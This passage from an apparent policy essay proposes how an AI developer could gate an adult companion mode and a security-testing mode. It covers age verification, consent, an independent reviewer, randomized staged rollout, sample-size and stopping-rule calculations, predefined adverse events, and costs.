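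Next, an outside firm confirms that each applicant is an adult, because outsiders can easily measure that firm's errors. The developer keeps age prediction running afterwards in case a child uses a parent's account. From 1 January 2027, chatbot operators in New York must either remove sexual and relationship features or establish that the user is an adult, according to Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*. An app-store rating would not be enough. Apple now gives apps with sexual or romantic companions a minimum rating of 18+, but Yildirim (2026), in *Apple to Place Stricter Age Restrictions on Dating Apps*, notes that this doesn't necessarily stop minors from using them.

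The design excludes adults only if they have asked to be kept out or seem to be in immediate crisis. In the second case, access pauses until a clinician has spoken to the person. Users are not asked about psychiatric diagnoses, because these are a poor guide to whether someone can weigh the risks.

### Consent, and somebody to say no

The consent session takes about 20 minutes, and applicants confirm their decision a day later, since a short delay does them little harm. The questions should test beliefs that could hurt people. A good one, based on Kirk and colleagues' trials of relationship-seeking models, could be whether people usually enjoy such a companion more after a month. On a 100-point scale, people in the trials rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones after the first conversation, but only four points more by the twentieth, and they became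 sadder about conversations ending. Anyone who answers yes gets an explanation and then a different question, so that guessing again doesn't help.

Users also start with a time limit that they can change, though an increase takes effect only after a day. Character.AI's customers typically spent two hours a day on the platform, according to the filing that Smalley describes, so seven hours a week would be a moderate starting point.

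The developer asks for consent again after three months and after any update that noticeably changes the companion. Such changes can hurt users. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of how companion use becomes harmful, told her AI companion, "I don't know what changed between us". The developer should therefore announce updates in advance so that people can leave first.

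An outside reviewer, perhaps a university team, approves the whole plan and can pause the mode. The reviewer receives a fixed yearly fee, because being paid per approval would give it a reason to approve. It checks a random sample of admissions rather than interviewing every applicant, which would teach it little. It also has access to the safety records and holds the list that determines who gets in first. The contract must prevent the developer from overruling a pause, or the reviewer will have no more power than OpenAI's wellbeing council had.

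### How large should the first group be?

A serious harm that affects one person in 2,000 could fail to appear among the first 5,000 people a developer admits, so three months without a serious harm would not prove that the mode is safe.

To find out how common the harm could still be, we look for the rate at which 5,000 people would all escape it only 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula, which here is

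(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06%.

The shortcut is to divide three by the number of people, which is why statisticians call it the rule of three: 3 ÷ 5,000 = 0.06%. If the developer then opened the mode to 10 million people, that rate would mean

0.0006 × 10,000,000 = 6,000 serious events.

Ten million users is a plausible number, since it is under 1% of the 1.2 billion weekly users in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The true rate may be much lower than 0.06%, or even zero, but the first 5,000 users are too few to show that. The calculation also assumes that the developer would have noticed an event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly and for how long a study looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero.

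For many of the harms that matter here, some cases will occur even if the mode causes none, so the count will not be zero. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a group of 5,000 would include seven or eight such people every week even if the mode had no effect on them. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, had the same problem. It was planned to include 1,250 treated patients, and the rule of three would have applied if none had liver trouble. But the researchers expected about 16 cases regardless of the drug, so they added a comparison group.

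The developer should have the reviewer randomly assign half the applicants to start now and half to wait three months. The convalescent plasma program did not randomize. Suppose that 0.2% of people like these would attempt suicide or enter a psychiatric hospital within three months without the mode, and that the mode doubles this to 0.4%. The comparison would need enough applicants to detect that difference.

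That depends on how often the developer is willing to be wrong. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). *Statistical primer* gives these choices the values 1.96 and 0.842. A slightly simplified version of its formula for each group is

(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.002 × 0.998 + 0.004 × 0.996) ÷ (0.004 − 0.002)² ≈ 11,700 people.

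The middle part measures how much the counts vary by chance. The last part is the difference squared, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. With 11,700 people in each group, the developer would expect about 23 events among those waiting and 47 among those with access. With 5,000 in each, it would expect 10 and 20. Chance produces a gap that large fairly often, so the developer would miss the doubling more than half the time.

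Some people won't answer the surveys. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, 89% of participants finished, and the share will probably be lower in a commercial product. Putting 15,000 people in each group would allow for losing 22% of them.

But it would be reckless to start by giving 15,000 people an untested mode. A smaller group can reveal the common problems first. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, an early sign of dependency. For every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model, instead of political ones with a colder model, about one additional person showed this pattern in their survey answers, which is far milder than a diagnosis. If the mode raised the rate from 18% to 27%, a difference of about that size, the same formula gives a sample of only about 340 people in each group to detect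 it.

So 500 people start first, while another 500 wait four weeks. If the results are acceptable, the larger comparison follows.

### Deciding in advance what counts as harm

The developer names the adverse events before launch, since afterwards it will be tempted to leave out the ones that occurred.

| Adverse event | Main source of evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model encourages self-harm or violence, or writes a sexual scene involving a child | Software scans, confirmed by a person | One confirmed case pauses the mode for everyone |
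| Suicide, a suicide attempt or admission to a psychiatric hospital | Monthly surveys, and a contact named by the applicant | The reviewer compares the groups after 20 and 40 events |
| Withdrawal from friends, or serious loss of sleep or work | Surveys before the start and after three months | The reviewer compares the groups at the end |
| Wanting the companion more while enjoying it less | Two weekly survey questions | The developer makes the companion less relationship-seeking |
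| Lasting distress after an update or a pause | A survey two weeks later | The developer changes how it handles the next one |

The table deliberately omits hours of use, because someone who chats for an hour a day may just have a hobby. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks of either the companion chatbot Replika or ordinary games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a 21-day trial of this kind with 183 people, in which word games were more habit-forming than the AI companion. The developer should look for what the chatting displaces instead of counting hours.

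Both groups must answer the same surveys. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) warns that a drug can look dangerous merely because doctors monitor its users more closely. A companion mode invites people to talk about their feelings, so a scan of its chats would probably find more despair than a scan of the waiting group's ordinary chats, even if both groups were equally unhappy. The scans are useful for finding faults in the model's replies, but the comparison between groups should not rely on them.

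People who have died or are in hospital can't answer surveys, so applicants name a contact whom the reviewer may approach. Two clinicians should then judge each unclear case without knowing which group the person was in. They won't always agree. OpenAI reports that when clinicians graded ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

### When to stop

Researchers often publish a medical trial's stopping rules before it begins. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the plan for a trial in multiple sclerosis, set 4% as the highest acceptable share of patients with a serious adverse event. It included a table of how many events would trigger a review at each stage, so nobody could raise the threshold after it had been reached. Two events would trigger a review when the trial had 13 to 27 patients, and ten would when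 it had 158 to 177.

The rule should be stricter for more serious harms. *Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938 and Effects on Biomarkers*, a trial of a probiotic, would have halted for review only if harms clearly exceeded twice the normal rate. Its 30 treated participants would normally have had 10 or 11 cases of fever over the trial, and the cut-off was 29. That is sensible for fever. In the companion trial, where 30 serious events are expected among 15,000 people anyway, the same approach would not trigger a review until about 73, which is far too many when the events are suicide attempts.

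Random assignment allows a quicker rule. If the mode does no harm, each serious event is equally likely to come from either group, so the chance that 15 or more of the first 20 come from the group with access is about 2%. The chance that 27 or more of the first 40 do is about the same. The reviewer stops admissions if either happens. At the assumed rates, the first check would come within about a month.

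If the mode doubled the risk, this rule would detect it only about 30% of the time at the 20-event check and roughly half the time at the 40-event check. A stricter rule would detect more harmful modes but also stop more harmless ones. Existing users keep their access during a pause unless the fault is in the model itself, because suddenly removing a companion could cause some of the distress that the trial is meant to prevent.

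### Publication and expiry

The developer announces the whole timetable before launch:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | 500 people start and 500 wait four weeks |
| 1 April | 15,000 more start and 15,000 wait |
| 30 June | The comparison ends, and those waiting may start if the reviewer agrees |
| 1 October | The reviewer publishes the results, whatever they are |
| 31 December | The mode closes unless the reviewer renews it |

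The reviewer publishes the results because a developer might delay releasing bad ones. Expiry guards against endless delays like Burzynski's, because a developer that never finishes the research loses the product. The developer should also charge no more for this mode than for the default one.

Users learn the closing date during the consent session and get 30 days' notice before it. Some will still be upset if the mode closes, but they will have known from the first day that it might.

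The developer should not open the mode to everyone after one good result. If the two groups of 15,000 each had 30 serious events, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 0.1 percentage points, so the mode could still be causing one additional serious event per 1,000 users, or 10,000 among 10 million. The next step might be to compare 100,000 people with access to 100,000 waiting for it, which would reduce the margin to about 0.04 points. If that comparison also goes well, the developer can drop most of the extra checks.

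### The same steps for a security tool

Now suppose the mode is for security testing, where the user's consent matters much less because strangers bear the risk.

| Step | Companion mode | Security mode |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of who could be harmed | Mainly users and people close to them | Owners of other networks, and people who depend on them |
| Check on the applicant | Adulthood | Identity, employer and record of security work |
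| Consent session and time limits | Needed | Drop out, replaced by a contract on permitted use |
| Proof of authority over the target | Not relevant | Must be added, for each system |
| Outside reviewer | Stays | Stays, with misuse reports from other developers |
| Capped first group | 500, then 15,000 | As many organisations as staff can check properly |
| Random delay | Needed | Drops out |
| Stopping rule | Mostly compares groups | One confirmed attack suspends the user and triggers a review of similar approvals |
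| Publication and expiry | Stay | Stay, without details that would help attackers |

The developer would drop the random delay here because the main danger is a rare disaster, which a comparison of this size would almost certainly miss. Even if 5,000 testers used the tool for a year and none attacked a stranger, the true rate could, by the rule of three, still be as high as six attackers per 10,000 testers, and one attacker might be enough to shut down a hospital. The developer therefore has to prevent attacks rather than wait to measure how often they happen.

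The most important addition is proof that the tester has authority to test the system. For a website, the developer could give the tester a random code to publish at that address. This would show that the tester controls the site, but an intruder who had already broken in could publish the code too. A member of the developer's staff should therefore phone the owner, on a number found independently, and obtain written permission that names the systems and the dates. The tool should then connect only to those systems, through a channel that the developer monitors.

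Testers could still copy the code and run it elsewhere, so the developer needs to keep records and know who the testers are. OpenAI's terms for security customers already treat a false application, or a failure to report changes to the information in it, as a material breach. That gives OpenAI grounds to end access, though possibly only after the damage is done. The developer should also carry insurance that pays network owners if an approved user damages their networks, because those owners never agreed to any contract.

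### What the checks would cost

For companion users, the cap causes the longest delay. A person admitted at once waits a day, and half the people in the main comparison wait three months. Everyone else waits at least until the results appear, eight months after the launch. That is a long time to deny adults something that may prove harmless, and many will use a rival service in the meantime. For a security tester, phoning the owner might add a day or two to a planned test. During an attack, the call could take too long, so urgent cases need staff on call.

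Money is a smaller problem for a large company. If the developer paid people $20 for each of four main surveys, the 30,000 in the main comparison would cost

30,000 × 4 × $20 = $2.4 million.

The design places a heavier burden on privacy because it collects proof of age, answers about mental health and the name of a contact, and it scans sexual conversations. To limit the damage from a leak, the age-check firm should pass on only a yes or no, and the reviewer should store survey answers separately from names. Applicants who refuse the data collection or scanning can't use the mode.

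Some adults will be excluded for worse reasons. If 3% of 10 million applicants had no acceptable identity document, 300,000 would be shut out unless the firm offered another way to prove their age. Crisis pauses would also become harder to handle as the mode grew. If 0.15% of users were paused each week, one clinician could handle the roughly 22 pauses among 15,000 users, but 10 million users would produce 15,000 pauses. At an hour each, those would take 375 clinicians working 40 hours a week. Many of the pauses would be mistakes, as with any screen for something rare.

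### When to offer no such mode

A developer should not open the companion mode unless it can keep children out and reliably stop the model from writing sexual scenes about them. OpenAI's engineers were having trouble preventing such scenes before the company shelved its own erotic mode.

A start-up with 3,000 customers can't run a comparison that needs 23,400 people. It could join other companies in a shared trial, although results for one model may not hold for another, or it could offer a milder companion. It should not treat a lack of evidence as permission to go ahead. A company of any size also should not go ahead if it won't let an outsider close the mode, particularly if its income depends on the heaviest users.

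A developer should refuse to open a gated mode for security work when a single misuse could kill people and the developer can't confirm the target or watch what the tool does. If a power company needs a security test that this rule excludes, the developer can run it for the company, much as *Asymmetry by Design* suggests.
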